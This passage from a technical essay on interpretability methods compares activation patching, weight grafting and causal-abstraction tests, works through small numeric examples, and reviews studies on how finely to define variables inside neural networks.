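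*Dynamic Weight Grafting*, the ICLR 2026 version of the work, keeps the same argument against patching. Its experiments used GPT-2 XL, Pythia 2.8B, Gemma 1.1 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. For the main results, Nief and colleagues fine-tuned each model on just under 10,000 short texts about 1,000 invented films, each co-starring two real actors. They gave the model a prompt such as "Brad Pitt starred in a movie with" and counted the answer as correct if the co-star's name was among the five most likely next tokens.

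| Positions with fine-tuned weights | Top-5 accuracy |
|---|---|
| First actor's name and last token | Close to the fully fine-tuned model in all four models |
| First actor's name only | Up to 28%, in GPT-2 XL |
| Last token only | 53% in Gemma, compared with 100% after full fine-tuning; much weaker in GPT-2 XL and Pythia |
| Every position except these | Near zero in all four models |

Activation patching would have trouble producing the single-position results. Fine-tuned weights at the actor's name can add the new fact there, and the pretrained weights at the last token can sometimes retrieve it. Fine-tuned weights at the last token can also sometimes retrieve the fact from a name that the pretrained model processed. The models therefore have two partly redundant ways to get the answer.

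These two routes may not explain everything. GPT-2 XL did much better than the other models when every position except the last had fine-tuned weights. In GPT-2 XL and Pythia, grafting every position except the actor's name also worked much better than grafting the last token alone. Nief and colleagues suggest that other positions retrieve some of the information too, but they didn't investigate this.

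Nief and colleagues also grafted single components between a model that had learned the type of task and one that had also learned the facts in the test. At the last token, grafting the attention output matrices and MLP blocks recovered most of the difference between the models in Gemma and Llama. Leaving out the output matrices lowered top-5 accuracy by 29% in Gemma and 41% in Llama. Earlier researchers had found that disabling attention harms factual recall more than disabling MLP blocks. Nief and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the damage that such methods do to earlier computations. That may be part of the reason, but the two experiments also measure different things. Disabling a component tests whether the model needs it, whereas grafting tests whether its weights differ in a way that matters. If both models already have the necessary attention patterns, grafting them will have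 little effect even if the model relies on them heavily.

For the same reason, grafting can't replace activation patching in most studies. In the indirect-object task, the donor and recipient runs use the same model, so $f_A$ and $f_B$ are identical and the first bracket is zero everywhere. All the differences between the runs come from the prompts. Grafting is used to study what training changed, and it requires two models close enough for one to use the other's weights.

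A model with mixed weights is also in a state that neither model was trained to handle, just as a narrow activation patch can create combinations that the model doesn't normally use. Nief and colleagues found that grafted models sometimes put most of their probability on punctuation or common words such as "the". In Gemma, grafting the output matrix and MLP block worked better than grafting the full layer that contains them, which is hard to explain if each graft simply adds what the component learned. They measured top-5 accuracy, which allows for some of this disruption but is lenient. In one Gemma example with only the last token grafted, the model gave "John" a probability of 90.1% and the correct "Uta" 0.8%, but the answer counted as correct because "Uta" was the fifth most likely token.

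## The view that the hypothesis sets the grain

Researchers who work with causal abstraction think no grain is correct in itself, so they don't assume that narrower interventions, such as edge patching and weight grafting, are better. The researcher states a hypothesis about what the network computes, and that hypothesis determines which parts of the network to treat as one variable. Geiger and colleagues want researchers to be free to choose single activations, directions or whole components as units, and they regard the usefulness of each choice as a hypothesis that experiments can refute. A coarse variable is legitimate if interventions on it match interventions on the parts it summarises.

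### Intervening and summarising in either order

Take a detailed causal model $L$ and a simple one $H$. A state of a model is a complete list of its variables' values. Two maps connect the models:

- The state map $\tau$ turns each state of $L$ into a state of $H$.
- The intervention map $\omega$ turns each intervention on $L$, from some agreed set, into an intervention on $H$.

Write $L_i$ for the state that $L$ reaches under intervention $i$, and $H_{\omega(i)}$ for the state that $H$ reaches under the matching intervention. The simple model is an abstraction of the detailed one if

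$$\tau(L_i) = H_{\omega(i)} \quad \text{for every } i \text{ in the set}.$$

On the left, the researcher intervenes on the detailed model and then summarises the result. On the right, the researcher summarises the intervention first and then carries it out on the simple model. Both procedures must produce the same outcome.

A sum of two variables shows how this works as a test. Let $S = u_1 + u_2$, and suppose a researcher wants to use $S$ as a cause of $Y$. The state map adds up $u_1$ and $u_2$ and leaves $Y$ alone. The intervention map turns "set $u_1$ to $a$ and $u_2$ to $b$" into "set $S$ to $a + b$". There are many ways of setting $S$ to 4:

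| $u_1$ | $u_2$ | $S$ | $Y$ if $Y = 3(u_1 + u_2)$ | $Y$ if $Y = 3u_1 + u_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 4 | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 12 | 8 |
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 12 | 4 |

In the first system, the simple model $Y = 3S$ is correct for every row. In the second, no simple model exists, because it would have to give $Y$ the values 12, 8 and 4 for the same value of $S$. Setting $S$ to 4 is then a treatment with several versions, and $S$ is not a usable variable for $Y$.

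Some coarse variables in a transformer pass this test because of the architecture. In GPT-2 small, everything after an attention layer receives the outputs of the layer's heads only as a sum, so all combinations of head outputs with the same sum give the same logits. The average activation of an MLP block's neurons has no such guarantee, because each neuron has its own output weights.

When the test passes, the coarse claim can also be the better explanation. In the first system, "$Y$ was 12 because $u_1$ was 4 and $u_2$ was 0" is true, but it suggests that a different split would have changed $Y$. "$Y$ was 12 because $S$ was 4" is more proportional in Woodward's sense because it leaves out the split, which made no difference. In the second system, the split does affect $Y$, so the coarse claim leaves out part of the cause.

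### Which interventions count

Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017), in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, defined a version of this condition for models with random inputs and called it an exact transformation. They also proved a more general form of the test for sums. Let $n$ causes $W_j$ affect $m$ outcomes through $Z_i = \sum_j A_{ij} W_j$, plus noise. If every column of $A$ adds up to the same number $a$, the average outcome depends on the causes only through their average:

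$$\bar Z = \frac{an}{m}\, \bar W + \text{noise}.$$

(The paper gives $a/m$, which omits the factor $n$.) Each column total is one cause's combined effect on all the outcomes, so the condition is that every cause has the same combined effect.

Two settings of the causes can give the same average outcome but different individual outcomes. Suppose $Z_1 = 2W_1$ and $Z_2 = W_1 + 3W_2$, so that the coefficients on each cause add up to 3. Setting $(W_1, W_2)$ to (4, 0) gives outcomes of 8 and 4, while setting it to (0, 4) gives 0 and 12. Both settings have $\bar W = 2$ and $\bar Z = 6$, but $Z_1$ differs. $\bar W$ is therefore a sound variable for $\bar Z$ but not for $Z_1$. Whether a coarse variable is legitimate depends on what it is supposed to affect.

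The result also depends on the agreed set of interventions, as Rubenstein and colleagues stress. If $Y = 3u_1 + u_2$ but every experiment gives $u_1$ and $u_2$ the same value, then the sum $S = u_1 + u_2$ passes, because $Y$ always equals $2S$. The usual indirect-object design likewise never varies the repeated name and its order separately, so a variable that mixes the two can pass.

Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, argue that exact transformation is too weak. If no interventions are allowed and the input never varies, two completely unrelated models are exact transformations of each other. The problem can remain even when the inputs vary freely. Suppose that in one model $X_1$ causes $X_2$ to take the same value, while in another neither variable affects the other. The only interventions allowed set $X_1$ in the first model and set both variables to the same value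 in the second. Each model is then an exact transformation of the other, although $X_1$ affects $X_2$ only in the first. A researcher who always patches two heads together from the same donor has the same problem, because the results fit both a model in which one head drives the other and a model in which it doesn't.

The problem in this example arises because the researcher can choose $\omega$ separately from $\tau$. Beckers and Halpern therefore let the state map $\tau$ determine the intervention map $\omega$. A detailed intervention corresponds to a simple one only if $\tau$ maps the detailed states it allows onto exactly the states that the simple intervention allows. They also require every state of the simple model to have a detailed counterpart. In a strong abstraction, every intervention on the simple model must have a counterpart too. A constructive abstraction is a strong abstraction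 in which each simple variable summarises its own group of detailed variables. These groups don't overlap, and some detailed variables may belong to none of them.

Overlap is banned because it can prevent the simple model's variables from being set independently. Suppose the detailed model is a grid of 100 by 100 pixels, and the simple model counts the black pixels in the upper half and the black pixels in the left half. The top left quarter belongs to both halves, so if all 5,000 pixels in the upper half are black, the left half must contain at least 2,500 black pixels. Using one count for the whole region that the two halves together cover avoids this problem. A layer's output and the output of one of its heads overlap in the same way, so they can't both be variables in one constructive abstraction.

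Intervening on only part of a group can have effects that the simple model doesn't capture. In another of Beckers and Halpern's examples, an object's mass, velocity and height determine its kinetic and potential energy. Setting only the mass rules out no combination of energies, because velocity and height can still vary, so under their rule it corresponds to doing nothing in the simple model. But it does change the object's energy. Beckers and Halpern avoid this mismatch by allowing only interventions that set all three quantities. Geiger and colleagues similarly count only interventions that set every variable in a group. Patching one head therefore does not test a hypothesis about the whole layer, even though it changes the layer's output.

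### Comparing a network with an algorithm

The simple model in a patching study is usually an algorithm with variables such as "the repeated name" or "the first pair is equal". Geiger and colleagues show that three operations are enough to reduce a network's variables to those of an algorithm. The researcher drops the variables that the algorithm doesn't mention, merges each remaining group into one variable, and then merges values so that, for example, many different vectors count as "true". This last step can introduce different versions of a treatment.

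One of their examples is a small network that finds the larger of two positive numbers. It has three hidden units:

$$y_1 = \max(0, x_1 - x_2), \quad y_2 = \max(0, x_2 - x_1), \quad y_3 = x_1 + x_2,$$

and its output is half of their total. For the inputs 3 and 5, the units are 0, 2 and 8, and the output is 5. Geiger and colleagues drop $y_3$, merge $y_1$ and $y_2$ into one variable, and reduce the values of this variable to an answer to the question "is the first number at least as large as the second?" The resulting algorithm returns the first number if the answer is yes and the second if it is no.

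They present the algorithm as an abstraction of the network. It gives the right output for every input, but it fails their own condition when we patch the merged variable. If the recipient is 3 and 5, and we copy $y_1$ and $y_2$ from a donor whose first number is larger, the algorithm predicts an output of 3, the recipient's first number. But the network returns (2 + 0 + 8)/2 = 5 if the donor is 5 and 3, and (6 + 0 + 8)/2 = 7 if the donor is 9 and 3. The donors have different effects because the network uses the size of the gap between the numbers, not which number is larger.

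Another of their examples passes. The task takes two pairs of shapes and returns "true" if both pairs match or neither does. The algorithm checks each pair, then compares the results. Geiger and colleagues set a network's weights by hand so that four neurons represent the first check and four others represent the second. Several activation vectors can represent "the first pair doesn't match", because different shapes give different values, but they all lead to the same answer. If the recipient has a matching pair followed by a non-matching one, its answer is "false". Copying the first four neurons from any donor whose first pair doesn't match changes the answer to "true", as the algorithm predicts. The paper's accompanying code checks this for patches between all 81 possible inputs.

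When researchers train a network on this task instead, the algorithm is not visible in its weights. But Geiger and colleagues report that a learned rotation of the hidden vector can reveal groups of directions that match the two checks. This method, distributed alignment search, uses the algorithm to find the site. The hypothesis determines both the size of the site and its orientation within the vector.

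Researchers usually score such a match by interchange-intervention accuracy. They sample patches from a distribution $P$, make each one in the network and in the algorithm, and count how often the outputs agree:

$$\text{IIA} = \Pr_{i \sim P}\big[\,\text{output of } L_i = \text{output of } H_{\omega(i)}\,\big].$$

If the donor and the recipient are always the same prompt, the score reduces to ordinary accuracy, and the algorithm for the larger number would score perfectly. Using donors that differ from the recipient makes the test harder. However, all the patched values come from real inputs, so the score is not evidence about values that no input produces.

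### Matching the unit to the purpose

Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) turn this view into practical advice in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*. They use "mediator" for any unit that a study treats as lying on the causal path from input to output, such as a neuron, a direction or an attention head. A good mediator, they say, should use little of the network, apply to a wide range of data, account for the behaviour and little else, and remain faithful to the original model. They specify that the causes must be non-trivial because the whole network, taken as one mediator, would do very well on breadth and faithfulness.

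How much each quality matters depends on the goal:

- A researcher who wants to explain a behaviour also needs units that people can understand. The survey calls this the hardest quality to measure.
- A researcher who wants to verify a hypothesis needs the network to change as the hypothesis predicts, which interchange-intervention accuracy measures. The units themselves can be hard to interpret, because the hypothesis supplies the meaning.
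- A researcher who wants to edit or steer a model mainly needs the edit to work, with few side effects and on new data.

This advice is sensible, but the qualities can conflict, so fixing the goal still leaves a choice to make. A smaller site may be less faithful, and the survey gives no rule for weighing size against faithfulness. It also points out that few studies measure whether a unit accounts for anything besides the behaviour in question. Most assume that a small, faithful set of units will do well on this too.

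*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, compares several kinds of unit on the same hypotheses. In its multiple-choice task, the hypothesised algorithm finds the position of the right answer in the list, then looks up the letter at that position. Some donor prompts differ from the recipient prompt in both the answer position and the letters, so the two variables predict different results. If the patch carries the position, the model should give the recipient's letter at the donor's position, but if it carries the letter, the model should give the donor's letter.

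The units were the full residual-stream vector at one token, single neurons (here meaning any single number in the vector), principal components (the directions along which activations vary most), features from a sparse autoencoder, and directions from distributed alignment search. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network trained to rewrite a vector as a combination of a few features out of many. Masks trained on the hypothesis selected which neurons, components or features to patch. The scores below are interchange-intervention accuracies in percent, averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets. The first three columns are for Gemma-2 2B and the last for Llama-3.1 8B.

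| Unit | Answer letter | Answer position | Continent of a city | Carried one in addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned directions | 95 (97) | 77 (93) | 75 (85) | 54 (65) |
| Neurons | 84 (99) | 63 (84) | 66 (71) | 47 (58) |
| Principal components | 57 (96) | 52 (81) | 63 (70) | 37 (56) |
| Autoencoder features | 73 (90) | 51 (65) | 64 (72) | 38 (55) |
| Full vector | 61 (100) | 44 (77) | 48 (62) | 35 (45) |

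In the best layer, the full vector scores 100% for the answer letter, slightly more than the learned directions, but for the answer position it scores 16 points less than they do. The best unit therefore depends on which variable the researcher is looking for, even in the same model and task, which is good evidence for the view that the hypothesis sets the grain. Autoencoder features generally did no better than neurons, although researchers designed them to be better units.

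The high scores of the learned directions are weaker evidence that directions are the natural unit, because distributed alignment search trains its directions to maximise the score that the benchmark then measures on new examples. Mueller and colleagues therefore call its success unsurprising and treat it as a ceiling for methods that learn features without a hypothesis.

The low scores are harder to interpret, because a failed test doesn't distinguish a wrong hypothesis from a wrong choice of unit. To test for a carried one, the benchmark patches the site from a run on 30 + 47, which needs no carry, into a run on 17 + 25, which does. If the site holds the carried one, the model should answer 32 instead of 42. No unit did well on this test, and in Gemma-2 all of them were at chance. The models may add in some other way, or they may represent the carry in a form that none of these units captures.

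The benchmark also tested the two signals that the indirect-object design does not separate. Wang and colleagues had found that four heads in layers 7 and 8 of GPT-2 small carry both the identity of the repeated name and its position. Mueller and colleagues fitted a simple model that predicts the logit difference from these two signals, then looked for the parts of the heads that hold each signal. The best assignment of whole heads gave position to three heads and identity to the fourth, with mean squared errors of 2.45 for position and 2.82 for identity. Learned directions within the heads lowered these errors to 2.20 and 2.08. Whole heads are therefore a reasonable first approximation for position but a worse one for identity.

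### What approximate agreement permits and conceals

None of these scores meets the exact condition, and trained networks are unlikely to meet it. Geiger and colleagues therefore also define approximate abstraction. The researcher chooses a measure of similarity between the two models' states, a probability distribution over interventions, and a statistic, such as the mean, to summarise the results. The simple model counts as an approximate abstraction if the resulting number is good enough.

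This permits coarse variables that are only slightly wrong. If $Y = 3.1u_1 + 2.9u_2$, setting $S$ to 4 with non-negative $u_1$ and $u_2$ gives values of $Y$ between 11.6 and 12.4. The sum fails the exact test, but $Y = 3S$ is off by at most 0.4 here, which is close enough for most purposes.

Each of the three choices can also conceal a failure. The similarity measure may ignore the difference that matters. In the earlier invented indirect-object example, two donors with the same repeated name gave logit differences of 3.5 and 0.5. Both make "Mary" more likely than "John", so a measure that records only which name is more likely would give the hypothesis "this head carries the repeated name" a perfect score. MIB uses the squared error on the logit difference for this task, which would reveal the problem.

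A mean score can hide where the failures are. A score of 0.9 may come from occasional failures on every kind of prompt, or from a sentence template that makes up a tenth of the prompts and fails every time. In the second case, the network probably does something different on that template. Reporting the worst case as well as the mean, or the score for each template, would show this.

The distribution over interventions can matter even more, as Asiaee shows with a small network that classifies handwritten digits. One simplified version keeps only the 256 units, of the 512 in one layer, whose activations vary most. To compare it with the original, Asiaee takes two images and copies each of the 256 units' values from one image's run into the other's with probability $p$. The score is how often the two networks then predict the same digit. It falls from 0.990 with $p = 0.1$, which replaces about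 26 units' values, to 0.689 with $p = 0.5$, which replaces about 128.

Each number is an average over a different population of interventions, so neither is the true fidelity of the simplified network. The population also affects how much the result depends on the choice of similarity measure. When $p$ was 0.2 or less, three measures gave results that Asiaee couldn't distinguish statistically. In the same comparison at $p = 0.5$, agreement on the predicted digit was 0.674, while a measure based on all the predicted probabilities gave 0.578.

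Asiaee recommends reporting scores for both weak and strong interventions. This seems right for a general claim about a simplified network, but a narrow hypothesis may justify choosing one population of interventions over the others. If the claim is about what happens when one name replaces another, the relevant population is donors with a different name, not random swaps of half the units. More samples make the estimate for a population more precise, but, as Asiaee acknowledges, they can't establish that the abstraction captures the right causal structure.

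### Metrics tested on systems with known answers

Researchers rarely know the right explanation of a trained network, so they can't easily check whether a metric rewards right explanations. Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, avoided this problem by simulating ten systems with accepted high-level explanations. The systems include a gas, a population of predators and prey, logic circuits, and a transformer compiled from a known program. For each system, they also made invalid explanations by breaking the match between explanation and system. Of more than thirty metrics, only causal ones reliably distinguished valid explanations from invalid ones. Comparing outputs without intervening, or measuring what information the parts contain, was not enough.

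Interchange-intervention accuracy detected only two of the six flaws in their hardest cases, which were small experiments with one subtle flaw each. It compares only final outputs, so an algorithm can score perfectly even if its intermediate variables don't match the network's. It also patches only the parts that the hypothesis mentions. Suppose $Y = 3(u_1 + u_2) + v$, and the hypothesis omits $v$ because $v$ is 0 on every prompt tested. No patch on $u_1$ and $u_2$ will reveal that $v$ affects $Y$.

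Méloux and colleagues propose a replacement, the causal abstraction error. One form of it works as follows:

1. Choose an intervention on the simple model at random, such as setting $S$ to 4.
2. Choose at random one of the detailed settings that match it, such as (1, 3).
3. In some trials, also overwrite the variables that the explanation leaves out with random values. The simple model treats this as no intervention.
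4. Run both models, summarise the detailed result and measure how far it is from the simple one.
5. Average the distances over many trials.

The second step tests for versions of a treatment, since different trials set $S$ to the same value in different ways. The third tests whether the omitted parts are irrelevant. The new metric detected all six flaws, but missed two of them when Méloux and colleagues removed the third step. For most systems, about 30 interventions were enough to tell a valid explanation from an invalid one. But if an explanation is wrong for only 1% of interventions, a researcher needs about 300 random ones for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

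The third step has a drawback. In the example with $v$, this step would count against the hypothesis even if $v$ stays at 0 on every prompt the hypothesis is about. In one of the six experiments, overwriting the omitted variables raised the error of the valid explanation and made the invalid one harder to detect. Méloux and colleagues also designed both the metric and the benchmark, and the benchmark's only transformers are compiled, which makes them much tidier than trained ones. The results are better evidence that interchange-intervention accuracy can miss serious flaws than that the new metric will work on a language model.

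Even a perfect metric would only evaluate the state map that the researcher supplies. Méloux and colleagues warn that a researcher could make this map complicated enough to pass the test. Constructive abstraction prevents groups of variables from overlapping, but it doesn't limit the complexity of the function within each group. Without such a limit, the test becomes trivial. A hypothesis can therefore set the grain only if something else restricts the map between the hypothesis and the network.

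## The view that variables must be justified outside the experiment

Reber argues that no formal procedure can restrict the map between a hypothesis and a network. Causal graphs, potential outcomes and mediation analysis all start from variables that somebody has already defined. Reber calls defining these variables a "subjective, pre-formal step that the formalism cannot provide and cannot validate".

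The step determines which hypotheses an experiment can test. A researcher who has a variable for the repeated name but none for the order of the names can't discover that the order made a difference. Reber's own example is the claim that an attention head causes a model to be truthful. Researchers can ablate the head, but the claim also needs a boundary between truthful and untruthful answers, which the ablation doesn't supply. Hernán's objection to "the effect of obesity" has the same form.

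Reber co-wrote the work on dynamic weight grafting, a more precise intervention than activation patching, and now considers it part of a pattern. Between 2022 and 2025, researchers repeatedly proposed interventions that turned out to measure something other than what they intended. For instance, causal tracing located factual recall in particular MLP layers, but its results didn't predict which layers were best to edit. Researchers usually responded by looking for a better intervention. Reber replies that "granularity is not validity", because making an intervention more precise can't establish what a variable means.

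This view seems right about granularity. A patch on the edge from a layer 7 head to a name mover's queries specifies the route exactly, but it does not show whether the signal it carries is "John is the repeated name" or "the repeated name came first".

### Checking variables by hand

Reber models the remedy on the work of John Snow, who went door to door in 1854 to find out which water company supplied each household, and so established that cholera spreads through water. For language models, Reber recommends describing each variable in ordinary language and having a language model judge whether a text has the attribute. Anyone with the same model and description can then repeat the measurement. Reber also recommends that people check samples of the variables and interventions. A critic can go through a hundred samples and improve the description. Finally, Reber wants researchers to publish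 the labelling procedure, which Reber considers arguably more valuable than the code.

Reber and colleagues tried a version of this to study how a text's attributes affect its score from a reward model, a model that rates answers. They had a language model rewrite each text to change one attribute, but the rewriting changed other things too. They corrected for this by rewriting each text twice, so that both texts in a comparison had been through the rewriter.

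Checking labels by hand works best for attributes that people can recognise in a text. They can confirm that a donor prompt repeats the name John, but they can't tell by reading a vector of 768 numbers that it carries the name and not the order. Checking by hand can therefore show that a label fits the prompt, but showing that it fits the vector still takes experiments with several donors.

### Matching any algorithm to any network

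Reber cites a theorem that seems to make such experiments worthless unless researchers restrict the map. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, studied alignment maps, which re-describe a layer's hidden vector $h$ as an equally long list of new coordinates $\phi(h)$. The map must be reversible. To patch one of the algorithm's variables, the researcher replaces the recipient's coordinates for that variable with the donor's and converts the result back:

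$$h' = \phi^{-1}\big(\text{swap}(\phi(h_{\text{recipient}}),\, \phi(h_{\text{donor}}))\big).$$

In distributed alignment search, $\phi$ is a rotation. Sutter and colleagues allowed any reversible function, and proved that some $\phi$ then makes the network match any algorithm for the task on every patch built from real inputs. They made five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
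- Different inputs always produce different hidden states in every layer. Sutter and colleagues prove that this holds with probability one for transformers with random weights, if rounding is ignored.
- For every layer and every possible answer, some hidden state makes the network prefer that answer to all others.
- The network is wide and deep enough to give each of the algorithm's variables its own neuron, in the right order, with at least one neuron per layer left over.
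- The network solves the task.

The proof builds $\phi$ one layer at a time. It first assigns a code to every hidden state that can reach the layer, and each number in the code is enough to identify the state. Suppose the recipient's code is (1, 2) and the donor's is (3, 4). Without a patch, $\phi^{-1}$ returns the original state, and the network gives its usual correct answer.

Swapping the first number gives (3, 2), a code that no unpatched state has. The 3 identifies the donor and the 2 identifies the recipient, so together they determine what the algorithm would answer after the swap. The code doesn't yet stand for any hidden state, so the proof assigns it an unused one that makes the network give that answer. An unused state is always available because there are only countably many swaps but uncountably many states that produce each answer.

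The map is in effect a lookup table of the algorithm's answers. The network contributes only different states for different inputs and the ability to produce each answer. Sutter and colleagues describe this as an extreme form of overfitting. The theorem doesn't guarantee that anyone could learn such a map from limited data.

They therefore also trained maps and tested them on new examples. In one task, a small network with three hidden layers made Geiger and colleagues' comparison of two pairs, with vectors in place of shapes. With linear maps, the match to an algorithm that checks each pair separately was much worse in the third layer. With a flexible non-linear map, the match was nearly perfect in every layer, so where the variables appeared to be depended on the map. The most complex maps also achieved over 80% interchange-intervention accuracy on untrained networks.

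The other main task was a version of the indirect-object task, with Pythia language models of 31 million to 410 million parameters. The algorithm's one internal variable was whether the giver was named first or second. Only the two largest models learned the task, but non-linear maps matched the algorithm to models of every size, and the match was perfect for models with random weights. The theorem assumes that the network solves the task, so these results go beyond it and suggest that a flexible map can learn the task itself.

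One algorithm for the pairs task, which stores the whole first vector, scored around 50% with every map, about chance. The non-linear map exceeded 99% on its training examples when there were 1,000 of them, but did not exceed 55% when there were 1.28 million. Sutter and colleagues conclude that the map probably lacked the capacity to fit the function in their proof. A test that uses a map of limited size can therefore still rule out some algorithms.

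### Counting the explanations that pass

The non-uniqueness doesn't depend on elaborate maps. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute exclusive or (XOR), which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network was small enough for them to search for explanations exhaustively, in two ways:

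- They looked for circuits that compute XOR perfectly on their own, then for ways to label each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate. There were 85 such circuits, with an average of 535.8 consistent labellings each, or 45,543 in total.
- They took two candidate algorithms and looked for groups of neurons that match the algorithms' variables with perfect interchange-intervention accuracy. They found 159 such matches, including some for each algorithm.

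As the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons each, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit search and from 8 to 3,700 for the algorithm search. No network had exactly one labelled circuit. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four gates. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

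These totals overstate the disagreement in one respect. Méloux and colleagues list all 24 labellings of a circuit from another XOR network, and two of them differ only in whether one neuron copies its first input or computes "first input or second input". These gates give different outputs only when the neuron's first input is false and its second is true. That never happens in an ordinary run, because the first input is false only when both of the network's inputs are true, and the second is true only when both are false.

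A patch can create this combination by taking the value of the first input from a run where both of the network's inputs are true and putting it into a run where both are false. The result would favour one of the gates, depending on whether the neuron ends up above or below its threshold. A further experiment could therefore distinguish between some of the surviving explanations.

Méloux and colleagues doubt that simplicity can single out one of the remaining explanations, since it would be odd to reject a quite different explanation just because it has one more neuron. They also question whether the explanation needs to be unique. Someone who only wants to predict or control a network may be content with any explanation that lets them do so. But the choice between explanations is unimportant only for interventions on which they agree.

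### Prediction and transfer

Reber says that researchers can validate restrictions such as linearity only by subjective judgement over the data. An experiment in Sutter and colleagues' appendix is evidence that this is too strong. In their main indirect-object experiments, the test sentences were new but could contain names from the training sentences. In the appendix, they used entirely different names for testing, with the 410-million-parameter model:

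| Model and map | Some names shared with training | All names new |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, non-linear | Near-perfect match | No match found |
| Trained, non-linear | Near-perfect match | Perfect match |
| Trained, linear | Close to perfect match | Reasonably good match |

The untrained model failed without anyone having to judge what the variable meant. Its map had apparently learned something about particular names, while the trained model's map had found something that carried over to other names. This difference is a good reason to attribute the variable only to the trained model, even though both models scored nearly 100% on the easier test.

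Transfer to new names doesn't establish whether the variable is linear, because both kinds of map still worked on the trained model. Testing on new names was also a choice, but it follows from the claim, because a variable that represents the order of the names should work whatever the names are.

Restricting the map can also help. Sutter and colleagues trained small networks to use one of two algorithms that always give the same output, "(a and b) or (b and c)" and "b and (a or c)". With linear maps, the algorithm a network was trained to use scored perfectly, while the other scored only about 0.75 or 0.65. With non-linear maps, both scored nearly perfectly on new examples, so held-out accuracy could not identify the right one. The comparison favours linear maps, however, because the training had put each variable into its own group of neurons. A linear map might miss a variable that a network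 stores in a non-linear form.

Linear maps can also find variables that aren't there. *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that these maps can link causally unrelated features so that the features together imitate the hypothesised variable. In a test of grammatical agreement, a map could make the subject's gender seem to control whether the verb was singular or plural. More flexible linear maps made such errors more likely, but plain rotations failed on tasks that needed the flexibility.

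The comments on Reber's post discuss whether unsupervised learning, which finds patterns in data without labels, or nonparametric statistics could avoid subjective choices. One commenter replied that unsupervised learning only moves the choice to the data and the algorithm. Reber agreed, and added that both approaches still need an input representation and assumptions such as independence or a measure of distance. According to Reber, the only way to check these assumptions is to look at what they produce in cases where we already know what looks right. Reber doesn't think this discredits interpretability, as long as researchers share their subjective choices along with their mathematics.

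This reply leaves more room for objective checks than the word "subjective" suggests. People who disagree about a method can still agree that it failed on a case with a known answer. Snow's study had a similar check. Going door to door established which company supplied each house, but the difference in cholera deaths made the water company a useful variable. Reber's argument supports the claim that researchers can't derive their variables from the formalism, but not the stronger claim that all choices of variables are equally good.

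### Stating what the evidence leaves open

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) accept much of this in *Position*, a paper on why causality matters for interpretability, but keep formal identification as a goal. They want researchers to state the quantity they are trying to estimate, the interventions that define it, and the equivalence class, which is the set of hypotheses that the evidence can't distinguish. Something is identifiable if it is the same under every hypothesis in the class. For instance, patching a set of components can establish that the patch changes a model's average output on some distribution of prompts, but not that these components are "the" mechanism, because patching other components may have the same effect.

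Joshi and colleagues, like Reber, think that human guidance has to enter somewhere, but they argue that theory can specify what guidance is missing. If sentiment and topic always change together in the data, no method can separate them without further assumptions, and the remedy is to collect texts in which one changes without the other. Joshi and colleagues compare this to two iron filings, one of them magnetised, which look and weigh the same and can't be told apart until somebody brings a magnet.

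How much a researcher needs to identify depends on the purpose. Steering a model may only require finding a group of directions that together contain a concept, while editing a single piece of knowledge may require finding the individual directions. Joshi and colleagues don't accept that practical success makes identification unnecessary, because a method that works on one set of prompts may fail on another. For example, the maps that matched untrained models stopped matching them when the names changed.

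In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, they found that roughly half could suggest more than the evidence supported. They based this on verbs such as "encodes", which some authors may use only by convention, so the share of real overstatements may be lower. Their recommendation is still practical for cases like the XOR network. A researcher who finds 85 perfect circuits can report any neuron they all share as a finding and list their differences as open questions.

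## Whether a module's effect divides among its operations

Patching a whole module can show that the module affects the output without showing which of its operations was responsible. Researchers can then patch the operations one at a time, but the separate effects need not add up to the module's effect.

Suppose an attention head reads a single position, so its output is the attention weight on that position times the value there. In the donor run, the weight is 0.9 and the value is 10. In the recipient run, the weight is 0.1 and the value is 2.

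| Copied into the recipient run | Head's output | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 | 0 |
| The weight | 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 | +1.6 |
| The value | 0.1 × 10 = 1.0 | +0.8 |
| Both, or the whole output | 0.9 × 10 = 9.0 | +8.8 |

The two single patches account for only 2.4 of the 8.8. The other 6.4 is an interaction, a change that occurs only when the weight and the value change together. If $a$ and $v$ are the recipient's weight and value, and $\Delta a$ and $\Delta v$ are the differences between the runs, then

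$$(a+\Delta a)(v+\Delta v) - av = v\,\Delta a + a\,\Delta v + \Delta a\,\Delta v = 1.6 + 0.8 + 6.4.$$

Copying from the recipient into the donor gives a very different result. The recipient's weight lowers the donor's output from 9 to 1, a loss of 8.0, and the recipient's value lowers it to 1.8, a loss of 7.2. Each loss includes the whole interaction, so their sum, 15.2, is far more than the 8.8 difference between the runs. A researcher who copied only from donor to recipient would call each operation barely sufficient, while one who copied only in the other direction would call each nearly necessary.

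Averaging the two directions gives 4.8 for the weight and 4.0 for the value, which add up to 8.8. But averaging splits the interaction equally between the two operations, and nothing about the head justifies an equal split.

If either the attention pattern or the values are the same in both runs, the interaction is zero and the effect divides exactly between the two. On the usual prompts, the values read by GPT-2 small's name movers are the same in both runs, so the heads' effect comes entirely from the change in their attention patterns. For a head that reads several positions, the interaction is the sum $\sum_j \Delta A_{ij}\,\Delta v_j$, whose terms can have opposite signs.

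Even when the effects of individual heads add up exactly to the layer's effect, the total can hide them. If one head in a layer contributes +3 to the logit difference and another contributes −3, patching the layer has no effect, although each head has a large one. Patching in the opposite direction swaps the signs, so the effects still cancel. In GPT-2 small, two "negative name mover" heads lower the score of the correct name, working against other heads that raise it. When Zhang and Nanda patched single heads, they missed one of these two when they measured probability but found both when they measured the logit difference.

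### Layers patched together and apart

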